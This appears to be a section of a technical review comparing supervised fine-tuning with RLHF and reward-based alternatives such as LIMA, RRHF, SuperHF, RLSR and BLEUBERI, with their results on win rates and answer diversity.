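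Raghavendra and colleagues matched the number of examples, but the SFT and DPO data differed in other ways. For summarisation, they used the same Reddit summaries and OpenAI comparisons as the 2020 study, so the written answers were still the weaker material. The two datasets also had different prompts. A preference pair contains two answers, one of which is usually decent, so DPO had more text to learn from than SFT did. Raghavendra and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on only the preferred answers, which would show how much of the benefit came from that extra text. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpfulness in their study and the summaries in Swamy and colleagues' work, so neither result comes from people choosing between models as OpenAI's labellers did.

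Raghavendra and colleagues also considered cost, using prices from earlier studies of $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer written by a person and $0.67 for a human preference judgement. These prices are closer than the usual argument for comparisons would suggest. When GPT-4o produced the data, a written solution cost about twice as much as a preference. The team recalculated its results for price ratios from 10 to 1 in one direction to 5 to 1 in the other. At most of these ratios, a developer did best to buy some written answers first and spend the rest of the budget on preferences. Written answers were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than a judgement.

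## Experiments that relied on supervised examples

In *LIMA*, the best-known case for supervised data, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, on only 1,000 written answers. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning, yet people preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

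### A thousand chosen answers

LIMA's examples included 400 from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories from a given premise. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts, all answered in the style of a helpful assistant.

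LIMA was not trained on comparisons, but readers' votes helped select more than half of its examples. Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each Stack Exchange question if it scored at least 10, and chose the stories from the most upvoted posts on another forum. LIMA was therefore trained partly to imitate answers that people preferred.

To evaluate LIMA, crowd workers compared its answer to each of 300 prompts with another model's answer, and either chose the better one or called them equal. The commercial models were the versions available in April 2023.

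| LIMA against | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that LIMA's answer was at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, but more than half of those cases were ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 76% of the comparisons, about as often as InstructGPT beat its own SFT baseline. LIMA beat DaVinci003 by about 132 wins to 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large by chance a little under one time in ten. With GPT-4 as the judge, LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 was larger, at 54% to 23%.

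The larger problem is that LIMA and the commercial models started from different pretrained models. If LLaMA was a better starting point than the model behind DaVinci003, LIMA could outperform DaVinci003 even if RLHF is the better method. Testing this would require applying RLHF to LLaMA 65B, or to LIMA itself, and comparing the results. Only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's starting point, and it was also trained by imitation, on 52,000 examples. The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca is good evidence that the choice of written answers can matter more than their number.

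LIMA's test was also fairly close to its training data. Colleagues of the people who wrote training examples wrote 230 of the test prompts, and the two groups had been in contact. When the researchers checked 50 test prompts, 43 had a related training example. They rated half of LIMA's answers to the 50 prompts as excellent and 12% as failures. On 20 prompts with no related example, the failure rate was 20%, so LIMA did generalise, although the sample was very small.

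### The claim that fine-tuning teaches format

Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which of its many learned formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

Some of their further experiments fit this well. LIMA was first trained without any conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After the team added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught the model much about the world. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve the model's responses, but filtering the training answers for quality and style raised ChatGPT's ratings of the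 responses by half a point on a six-point scale.

If pretraining supplies the abilities, SFT and RLHF both mostly select among things the model can already do. The hypothesis therefore supports SFT over RLHF less directly than it might seem to, and which method selects better remains open.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that writing and selecting such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale. They also acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can easily produce a weak answer. With only 13 training examples about harmful requests, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Reinforcement learning plausibly helps with unlucky samples, because it trains on the model's own bad answers.

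### Imitating a stronger model's style

Other supervised models learned from answers written by a stronger model. By early 2023, several seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Most of the answers came from conversations users posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs on 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

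On tests with known answers, however, broad imitation did not improve LLaMA's scores on any of the team's benchmarks, which covered factual questions, coding and general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before any imitation and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation did change the style of LLaMA's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation is completely wrong.

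Imitation could raise accuracy when its examples matched the test. After training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, the same LLaMA model scored 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and that developers would gain more from a better pretrained model.

This weakens any argument that rests on crowd workers' preferences, including LIMA's. People without expert knowledge or much time can miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer. But InstructGPT's win over its SFT baseline rests on the same kind of judgement, and its reward model was trained on such judgements too. The accuracy results also don't show that RLHF would have done better, because the team did not try RLHF on the same LLaMA models. The team lists this among the things that might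 change its conclusions.

### When the written answers come from an RLHF-trained model

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so a model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers learns indirectly from human comparisons. It needs no reward model of its own, but its labelled targets would have been different without the one used to train ChatGPT.

Success with such answers shows that developers need not repeat RLHF for every model, but not that people could have written equally good answers without it. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic with more training on ChatGPT's output, because the models learned to decline requests in a similar way. The team did not have to collect new judgements about harmful answers, but OpenAI had already collected such judgements for ChatGPT. The team also notes that the model being copied sets a rough upper limit on this kind of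 imitation.

LIMA is better evidence for the counterargument, because people wrote nearly all of its answers. Its win over Alpaca also shows that answers from an RLHF-trained model are not automatically better, since Alpaca's 52,000 came from DaVinci003. However, *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* reports that Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest answers in the Alpaca set beat the same model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples by 46% to 28%, with the rest ties. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Google's PaLM 2 gave nearly the same figures. The result is probably partly because long answers make very good training data and partly because these judges rate long answers more highly.

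A more recent comparison also gives some support to machine-written text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two versions of an open model, one tuned only on human-produced instructions and one tuned partly on data from ChatGPT. The human-only version scored lower on some benchmarks. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about whether people or models should write the answers. One possible reason for the lower scores is that a single model's answers vary less than those of many people, which would make them easier to imitate.

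### Choosing the best of four answers

A developer can also keep the reward model but replace reinforcement learning with imitation. In the simplest method, best-of-$n$ fine-tuning, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer uses the highest-scoring one as a labelled target.

Of the three moon-landing answers given earlier, the one about pictures scores highest and the list of further requests scores lowest. The SFT model writes the answer about pictures 30% of the time. If it writes four answers, the one about pictures becomes the target unless it is missing from all four, which has a probability of $0.7^4$, or 24%. The list becomes the target only if the model writes it all four times.

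| | Pictures | Rocket | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Best of four | 76% | 24% | 0.2% |
| Best of four, repeated from there | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The middle row shows the result SFT on the chosen answers would reach with unlimited samples and a perfect fit. It falls between the RLHF optima for $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, although nobody chose a value for $\beta$. A second round of choosing answers and training on them has the same effect as choosing the best of 16 from the start, so repeating the process can quickly remove variety from the answers.

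Like a reward in RLHF, this procedure allows different phrasings. If two correct phrasings have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal scores, and the developer breaks ties at random, the chosen answers keep the ratio of 3 to 1. But if the reward model scores the first phrasing even slightly higher, the second becomes the target only when the first is missing from the sample, and the ratio rises to about 7 to 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 has as much influence as a real difference of 10.

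Whether best-of-$n$ fine-tuning counts as supervised learning is partly a question of terminology. It uses the same loss as SFT, but the model learns from scores of its own attempts. In terms of the REINFORCE update, it gives the best answer a weight of one and the others a weight of zero.

### Learning the order of the answers

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, also use the answers that lose. They take the average log-probability per token that the model gives each answer, $p_i$, and compare it with the reward model's score, $r_i$. The loss is

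$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

plus the ordinary SFT loss on the best answer. A pair contributes only if the model finds the worse answer more probable. Say the four sampled answers are these, with invented numbers:

| Answer | Score | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures for everyone to see | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Rocket and moon rocks | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Astronauts met people living there | −1.0 | −1.0 |
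| A list of further requests | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The pictures answer should be the most probable, but the rocket answer is ahead of it by 0.2 and the people-on-the-moon answer by 0.1. The other four pairs are already in the right order, so the ranking loss is 0.3. Training raises the probability of the pictures answer and lowers the probability of those two. The ranking term does not affect the list answer, because it is already in last place.

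Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using Anthropic's dataset of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In most runs, the model wrote four answers per prompt before training began, and the team added the two from the dataset. RRHF raised the average score from −1.18 to −1.03, the same score as PPO. Human annotators preferred RRHF's answer 27 times and PPO's 25 times, with 48 ties. The trained model's average score came close to that of the best answers it had learned from, so the team calls RRHF a best-of-$n$ learner.

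In one setting, removing the ranking term lowered the average score from −1.03 to −1.14, which suggests that imitating only the best answer works less well than also using the rejected ones.

Sampling new answers from the model as it trained had a larger effect. The score rose to 0.34, but the answers became friendly and empty, mostly thanking the user and offering more help. Adding a KL penalty made the text reasonable again and lowered the score to −0.86, which was still better than either PPO or the original RRHF. This was the best usable version, but it relied on sampling during training and a KL penalty, two parts of RLHF that RRHF was designed to avoid.

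### Imitation with a penalty for drifting

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) included both of those parts in *SuperHF* from the start. They hypothesized that the reward model is the important part of RLHF and that PPO may be unnecessary. The policy generates a batch of answers (16, for example), the reward model picks the best, and one SFT step makes that answer more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model.

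SuperHF's KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from RLHF's. Suppose the starting model writes two good answers equally often, and training removes one of them. RLHF's penalty for this is $\log 2$, about 0.7 before multiplying by $\beta$, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. SuperHF's penalty grows without limit as the removed answer's probability approaches zero. In SuperHF runs without the penalty, the model reached the highest scores but gave nearly the same answer to different prompts. With the penalty, it scored slightly lower and its answers stayed almost as varied as before training.

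All the models had about 7 billion parameters. Over a range of training settings, 85% of SuperHF runs improved the reward, compared with 15% of PPO runs. Once the team had found good settings for each method, the two were about equally stable. SuperHF reached higher scores when both began from an instruction-tuned model, but it took about six times as long to train. Mukobi and colleagues spent months tuning PPO, which suggests that it is hard to use, but it remains unclear how a better-tuned version would have compared.

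RRHF and SuperHF are evidence that a developer can do without PPO and its value function, at least for models of this size. Both methods still depend on human comparisons, a reward model trained on them, and usually answers from the model being trained. The experiments therefore support the claim that an imitation loss can be enough, but they provide little evidence for the separate claim that written answers can be enough.

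Mukobi and colleagues' simplest baseline dropped the reward model too. It was LLaMA fine-tuned on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 human comparisons. GPT-4 ranked SuperHF first overall among eight models, but favoured this baseline over SuperHF in direct comparisons. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning Alpaca on the preferred answers in their dataset lowered its average reward-model score from −1.18 to −1.46. The preferred answers scored only −1.24, so Alpaca was learning from text that scored lower than its own. Imitating preferred answers should help a model whose own answers are worse, as plain LLaMA's were, and may harm one whose answers are already better.

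### Current pretrained models

Pretrained models have improved greatly since LIMA, but some still need to learn to answer instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows Ministral 3 3B Base, a recent small model, continuing the text of an instruction instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did.

This may change, because developers can include instructions in pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn web documents into instructions and answers, about three pairs per document. The researchers pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on datasets of this material containing up to about 300 billion tokens, 400,000 times as much text as LIMA's training set. If a model pretrained this way needed only 1,000 examples afterwards, that would be weak evidence that instruction following requires little supervised data. LIMA's result is also open to this concern, since most of its examples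 came from public websites that a model pretrained on web text may already have been trained on.

Researchers still disagree about how many examples SFT needs. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that they agree mainly on the need for a good pretrained model and varied, high-quality data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 SFT models and found that some combinations of training data and task worked for every pretrained model, while the results of others varied substantially between models. A set of 1,000 examples that suits one model may therefore suit another less well.

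The claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format has held up in part. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that supervised fine-tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens. But critics, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which is hard to explain if the model already has the ability.

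Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle what the hypothesis means. They measure how much information a model lacks for a task $T$ by the length of the shortest program that reaches a score $\delta$ with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

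Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use them. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest such program, so the team looked for short programs that work. They tested the open models SmolLM3 and Olmo3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. LIMA's examples would take up roughly 3 megabytes as plain text.

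Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained usually took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same performance. Therefore, even if post-training adds few new abilities, it makes existing ones much easier to access.

However, the measure does not favour SFT over RLHF, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it. A 151-kilobyte change to the weights would count as equally superficial whether a developer found it with a million comparisons and a long reinforcement learning run or with a handful of written answers.

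## Experiments that test the phrasing argument

According to the phrasing argument, SFT holds a model back because it treats every departure from the stored answer as a mistake. An experimenter can test this by letting the model write its own answer and rewarding it for how close that answer comes to the stored one, which serves only as a reference. Two studies from 2025 trained models this way and compared them with SFT models trained on the same answers. Unlike the InstructGPT comparison, these studies changed only the training method.

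### A reward for similar meaning

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, measured closeness in meaning. They used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(y)$ is the list for the model's answer and $E(y^*)$ the list for the reference answer, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

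$$r(x, y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert \, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}$$

The reward is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. If the stored answer is "Astronauts rode a rocket to the moon", the paraphrase "People flew to the moon in a rocket" should get a high reward. The false answer in which people fly to the sun may score nearly as high because it is about almost the same things.

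Wang and colleagues at Inflection AI fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They took 100,000 prompts with answers from each of two public collections, TULU and INFINITY. In the RLSR runs, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards those with higher rewards. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. As a precaution, the team subtracted a point from any answer that repeated a long passage.

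The main test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in per cent, for the smaller of the two embedding models the team tried.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TULU | 0.2 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-8B, INFINITY | 0.2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
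| Qwen-7B, TULU | 9.0 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-7B, INFINITY | 9.0 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen-32B, TULU | 6.0 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen-32B, INFINITY | 6.0 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the result for Qwen-7B on INFINITY, where SFT reached 21.01%, RLSR 26.34%, and SFT followed by RLSR 30.73%. RLSR beat SFT in four of the six rows, and SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT in all six, though the combined runs had more training than either method alone.

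The choice of written answers affected win rates more than the choice of training method. Training on INFINITY instead of TULU raised the SFT models' win rates by 11 to 23 points, while using RLSR instead of SFT changed win rates by between −4 and +8 points. This fits LIMA's lead over Alpaca, which also came from better answers.

Some of RLSR's lead depends on the correction for length. Its models wrote shorter answers than the SFT models in most of these runs. Without the correction, the figures for Qwen-7B on INFINITY are 19.56% for SFT, 22.57% for RLSR and 22.64% for SFT followed by RLSR. RLSR still leads SFT, but by only 3 points, and doing SFT first makes almost no difference. For Qwen-32B on TULU, SFT is slightly ahead without the correction.

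The team also ran 18 benchmarks that mostly have fixed answers, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and bias. For Qwen-7B on INFINITY, RLSR did better on 14 of them. SFT scored higher on HumanEval, a programming test (63.4 to 57.9), and on MuSR, a reasoning test (45.8 to 41.9). It was also ahead by less than a point on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on BBH, a mixed set of hard tasks.

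Counting benchmark wins overstates how much RLSR improves the models, because SFT often made them worse than they were before fine-tuning. Llama-8B scored 65.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before fine-tuning, 57.0 after SFT on TULU, and 65.0 after RLSR. RLSR wins here by leaving the model's knowledge nearly intact, which is a real advantage, but word-for-word imitation may not be the reason for SFT's losses. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each model family in RLSR, but used a single rate for SFT that was 10 to 30 times higher. SFT might have done less damage at a lower rate.

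### A reward for shared words

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used a reward that looks unsuitable for this purpose. BLEU is an old measure from machine translation that counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words an answer shares with the reference. If $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, the score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

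where the $w_n$ are weights and $\mathrm{BP}$ is a brevity penalty. The penalty equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and $e^{1 - r/c}$ if the answer has $c$ words and the reference has a larger number, $r$. With several references, BLEU counts a run that occurs in any of them. It takes no account of meaning, so a perfect paraphrase in entirely new words scores close to zero. Chang and colleagues tried it because it agreed with people's preferences almost as often as good reward models did.

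The main experiment trained models on the same 5,000 prompts in several ways. SFT trained the model to copy the reference answers. The other runs used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, each with a different reward: the score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data, BLEU, or a random number. The random reward was a necessary control because earlier work had found that random rewards could improve Qwen's mathematics models, apparently by bringing out abilities they already had.

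The figures below are averages over four sets of instructions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
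| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU came within about a point of the reward model and scored nearly 5 points higher than one pass of SFT. The random reward barely improved that model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from the other rewards came from what they measured. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT scored 33.2, BLEU 32.2 and the reward model 31.6. Llama had a different starting point because the team had first trained it with SFT on 50,000 examples so that it could answer instructions.

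The last row shows SFT trained for as many steps as GRPO. GRPO took 1,250 steps to go through the 5,000 prompts, because every prompt produced eight answers, while one pass of SFT took far fewer. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for 1,250 steps, it scored 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, level with the reward model, and beat every other method on Qwen2.5-3B. They still judge BLEU to be largely competitive, but they say that no strictly fair comparison exists, because the two methods optimise in fundamentally different ways. Equal steps may favour SFT, because it learns from a full reference answer at every step, or GRPO, because it uses far more computation to write answers. Still, most of SFT's apparent deficit in the main experiment came from stopping its training early.

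The choice of prompts also helped BLEU. The 5,000 prompts were chosen from a pool of 50,000 because the untrained model's answers to them had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 on random prompts and 33.4 on the easiest, which was slightly worse than no training. The reward model did about as well on prompts chosen by its own scores as on those chosen by BLEU, so selecting prompts by BLEU did not put it at a disadvantage.

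A single reference answer should do the most harm in creative writing, where good answers differ most. On the creative tasks in WildBench, one of the four test sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 after one pass of SFT. Chang and colleagues describe these results as similar, though the SFT model was more than 6 points behind. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT scored highest at 66.8, followed by BLEU at 66.4 and the reward model at 63.3. Chang and colleagues do not report creative-writing scores for the longer SFT runs, which would have been a more informative comparison.

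Two annotators also compared the GRPO versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model, on 120 prompts. One annotator found the BLEU model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model version's answer in the remaining 47.5% of cases. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, but they had not seen any outputs beforehand and did not know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was only fair. The evaluation supports the claim that BLEU can stand in for a reward model, but neither annotator judged the SFT model, so the comparison with SFT relies on an automatic judge.

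### Why a reward tied to wording did so well

BLEU tolerates paraphrase much less than a reward model or an embedding does, yet it produced nearly the same results. If tolerance of paraphrase were the main benefit of a reward, BLEU should have done badly.

An example shows how this can happen. It uses the three earlier answers to the moon-landing prompt (A is a good paraphrase, B is the stored answer and C is the false answer about the sun) and adds a fourth, D, which copies B but changes the last word. Because the sentences are so short, the calculation uses only runs of one and two words, weighted equally.

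| Answer | Single words shared | Two-word runs shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: People flew to the moon in a rocket | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 0.52 |
| B: Astronauts rode a rocket to the moon | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| C: People flew to the sun in a rocket | 4 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 0.38 |
| D: Astronauts rode a rocket to the sun | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0.85 |

BLEU gives the good paraphrase, A, only about half the maximum score, but still ranks it above C, since a true answer about the moon has to contain the word "moon". The ranking matters much more than the exact scores, because reinforcement learning compares each answer with the average. If the model writes A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, the average score is 0.48. A scores just above that, so the first reinforcement step makes it slightly more likely, whereas an SFT step towards B made it less likely.

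This leniency lasts only until B becomes common enough to raise the average past 0.52, when training starts to push A down as well. If training with BLEU continued indefinitely on this one prompt with no KL penalty, the model would end up writing B every time, as it would with SFT. In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, the model went through the prompts once and wrote eight answers to each. Because the answers were several hundred words long, it would almost never have written the reference itself, so in practice BLEU was used to compare imperfect attempts.

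Answer D shows BLEU's weakness, because it is false but scores far above the correct paraphrase. However, BLEU can only reward an answer like D if the model writes one, and a model that has not memorised the reference is unlikely to reproduce it with just one change that makes it false. BLEU can therefore work for choosing between a model's own answers, even though it would work poorly on answers designed to exploit it.

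Chang and colleagues also tested tolerance of paraphrases more directly, though they did not present the experiment that way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with five reference answers each, once with BLEU and once with BERTScore, which compares texts by embeddings of their words in context and so gives more credit to paraphrases. Both models averaged 44.2. Accepting more phrasings by adding references did not help either. BLEU scored 45.3 with only the single reference from the dataset, and a reward model scored 44.1 on the same prompts. Differences of a point are too small to rank these methods, but if the penalty on paraphrases did much damage, reducing it should have visibly improved the scores.

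The quality of the reference mattered more than how strictly the program matched it. The average was 42.4 with references from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 34.6 with references from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about the same as no training. The Gemini answers averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so the brevity penalty probably lowered the score of almost everything it wrote.

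The claim about tolerance correctly describes the training objectives, but these experiments do not show that tolerance explains much of the practical benefit of reinforcement learning. The reward needs to rank a model's own attempts roughly in order of quality, and even a crude, wording-based measure can do that. The longer SFT runs also suggest that, on average, penalising paraphrases did little harm to Qwen. Wang and colleagues' results are more favourable to tolerance, but they did not compare their embedding reward with a strict, wording-based one, so they cannot separate the effect of tolerance from the effect of training on the model's own answers.

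### Building on the model's own phrasing

Evidence for the claim about familiar wording is stronger. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-3B began 52% that way, although the word appeared in under 1% of the reference answers. After training with the reward model, the 7B model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!" and the 3B model began 71% that way. Neither opening was common before training, and the Llama models hardly used them.

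BLEU gives no credit for words missing from the reference, so the models did not learn "Certainly!" by matching the references. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a weak tendency from Qwen's pretraining. This could happen if the answers that opened politely were also the ones that followed the instruction, because reinforcement learning rewards every token of a good answer. SFT models mostly kept the untrained model's openings, and about 20 to 25% of their answers started with "To", as in "To address your query".

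Familiar wording helps little if the model can't already produce a good answer. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.0 on it before fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the TULU answers raised this to 58.4, but RLSR on the same answers raised it only to 20.6. Training on INFINITY with SFT raised the score to 46.2, while RLSR did not change it. Qwen-7B started at 42.0, and RLSR raised its score to the fifties with both datasets, close to SFT with one and higher than SFT with the other.

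The simplest explanation is that Llama rarely satisfied such instructions on its own, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. The embedding may also have contributed, because an answer in the wrong format can have nearly the same meaning as one in the right format. SFT has neither problem, since it trains directly on a suitable answer. When Wang and colleagues ran SFT on TULU and then RLSR, Llama reached 62.7, higher than with either method alone.

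Chang and colleagues, however, found that Qwen models did worse when SFT came before GRPO than when GRPO started from the pretrained model. Qwen's pretraining data probably included many instructions, so demonstrations had less to add and may have done harm by moving the model away from its own style. Together, the two studies support building on a model's own wording when it can already answer reasonably well. A weaker model first needs examples of text it would not have produced.

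### How much the answers vary

The remaining claim is that a model trained with a reward will give more varied answers. The standard measurements come from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. The RLHF versions started from the SFT versions and were trained with PPO, using a KL weight of 0.05 in the summarisation runs.

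To measure variety, they had each model write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and applied three measures:

- **Wording:** the number of different runs of one to five words in the 16 answers, adjusted so that short answers are not at an advantage.
- **Meaning:** one minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, so that identical answers score 0.
- **Logic:** how often a second model finds that sentences from two answers contradict each other, as opposed to one implying the other.

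By these measures, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. It also reduced the variety among answers to different prompts, comparing one answer from each. This second reduction was smaller and appeared on only some of the measures, but it suggests that an RLHF model has a recognisable style whatever the question. The claim about variety is therefore false for ordinary RLHF, as expected from the formula for the optimal policy.

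Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models generalised better than SFT models. They tested the summarisation models on news articles, and the instruction models on other people's prompts and on requests with several steps. When GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers, the RLHF models did better on both familiar prompts and these new ones. Their lead grew as the prompts became less like the training data, although the researchers note that other measures of generalisation gave a less clear picture. They describe the result as a trade-off between generalisation and variety.

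That trade-off need not be a fixed property of the two methods. The SFT summariser had again learned from Reddit users' own, weaker summaries. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT could match or exceed reinforcement learning on new variants of two decision-making tasks once its data included varied prompts and written-out reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, SFT generalises well to new problems if the methods needed to answer them were common enough in its data. In the same model, reinforcement learning ends with a balanced spread over the possible answers. Kirk and colleagues measured the opposite, so the model's assumptions probably leave out whatever narrows the range of answers in real models.

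### Where variety disappears

SFT can reduce variety too. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Two of these versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checking the output against a known answer or a test. The Think version learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model and learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

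The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

In the Think version, nearly all the loss of variety happened during SFT. This agrees with the mathematics of imitation, since the model had only two writers to match. Further SFT on broader data restored some variety to a model that had already lost most of it. Other models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average. On story writing, though, those models won only about half of their comparisons with the pretrained model, so they may have kept their variety there because training had barely changed their stories.

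None of these runs used RLHF with a reward model, so they cannot overturn Kirk and colleagues' result. DPO is the closest to it, and it did remove a good deal of variety in the Instruct version. The Olmo measurements show that a comparison between SFT and a later stage depends heavily on how varied the SFT data was. A developer who starts from a narrow SFT model may find that preference training has little variety left to remove.

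*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) shows the effect of too much SFT on a mathematics task. When SFT continued until the model had almost memorised its data, its average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, fell from 0.184 to 0.024. First-attempt accuracy rose only from 15.2 to 15.8, while the benefit of allowing several attempts shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2. Uncertainty about tokens differs from variety in whole answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently.
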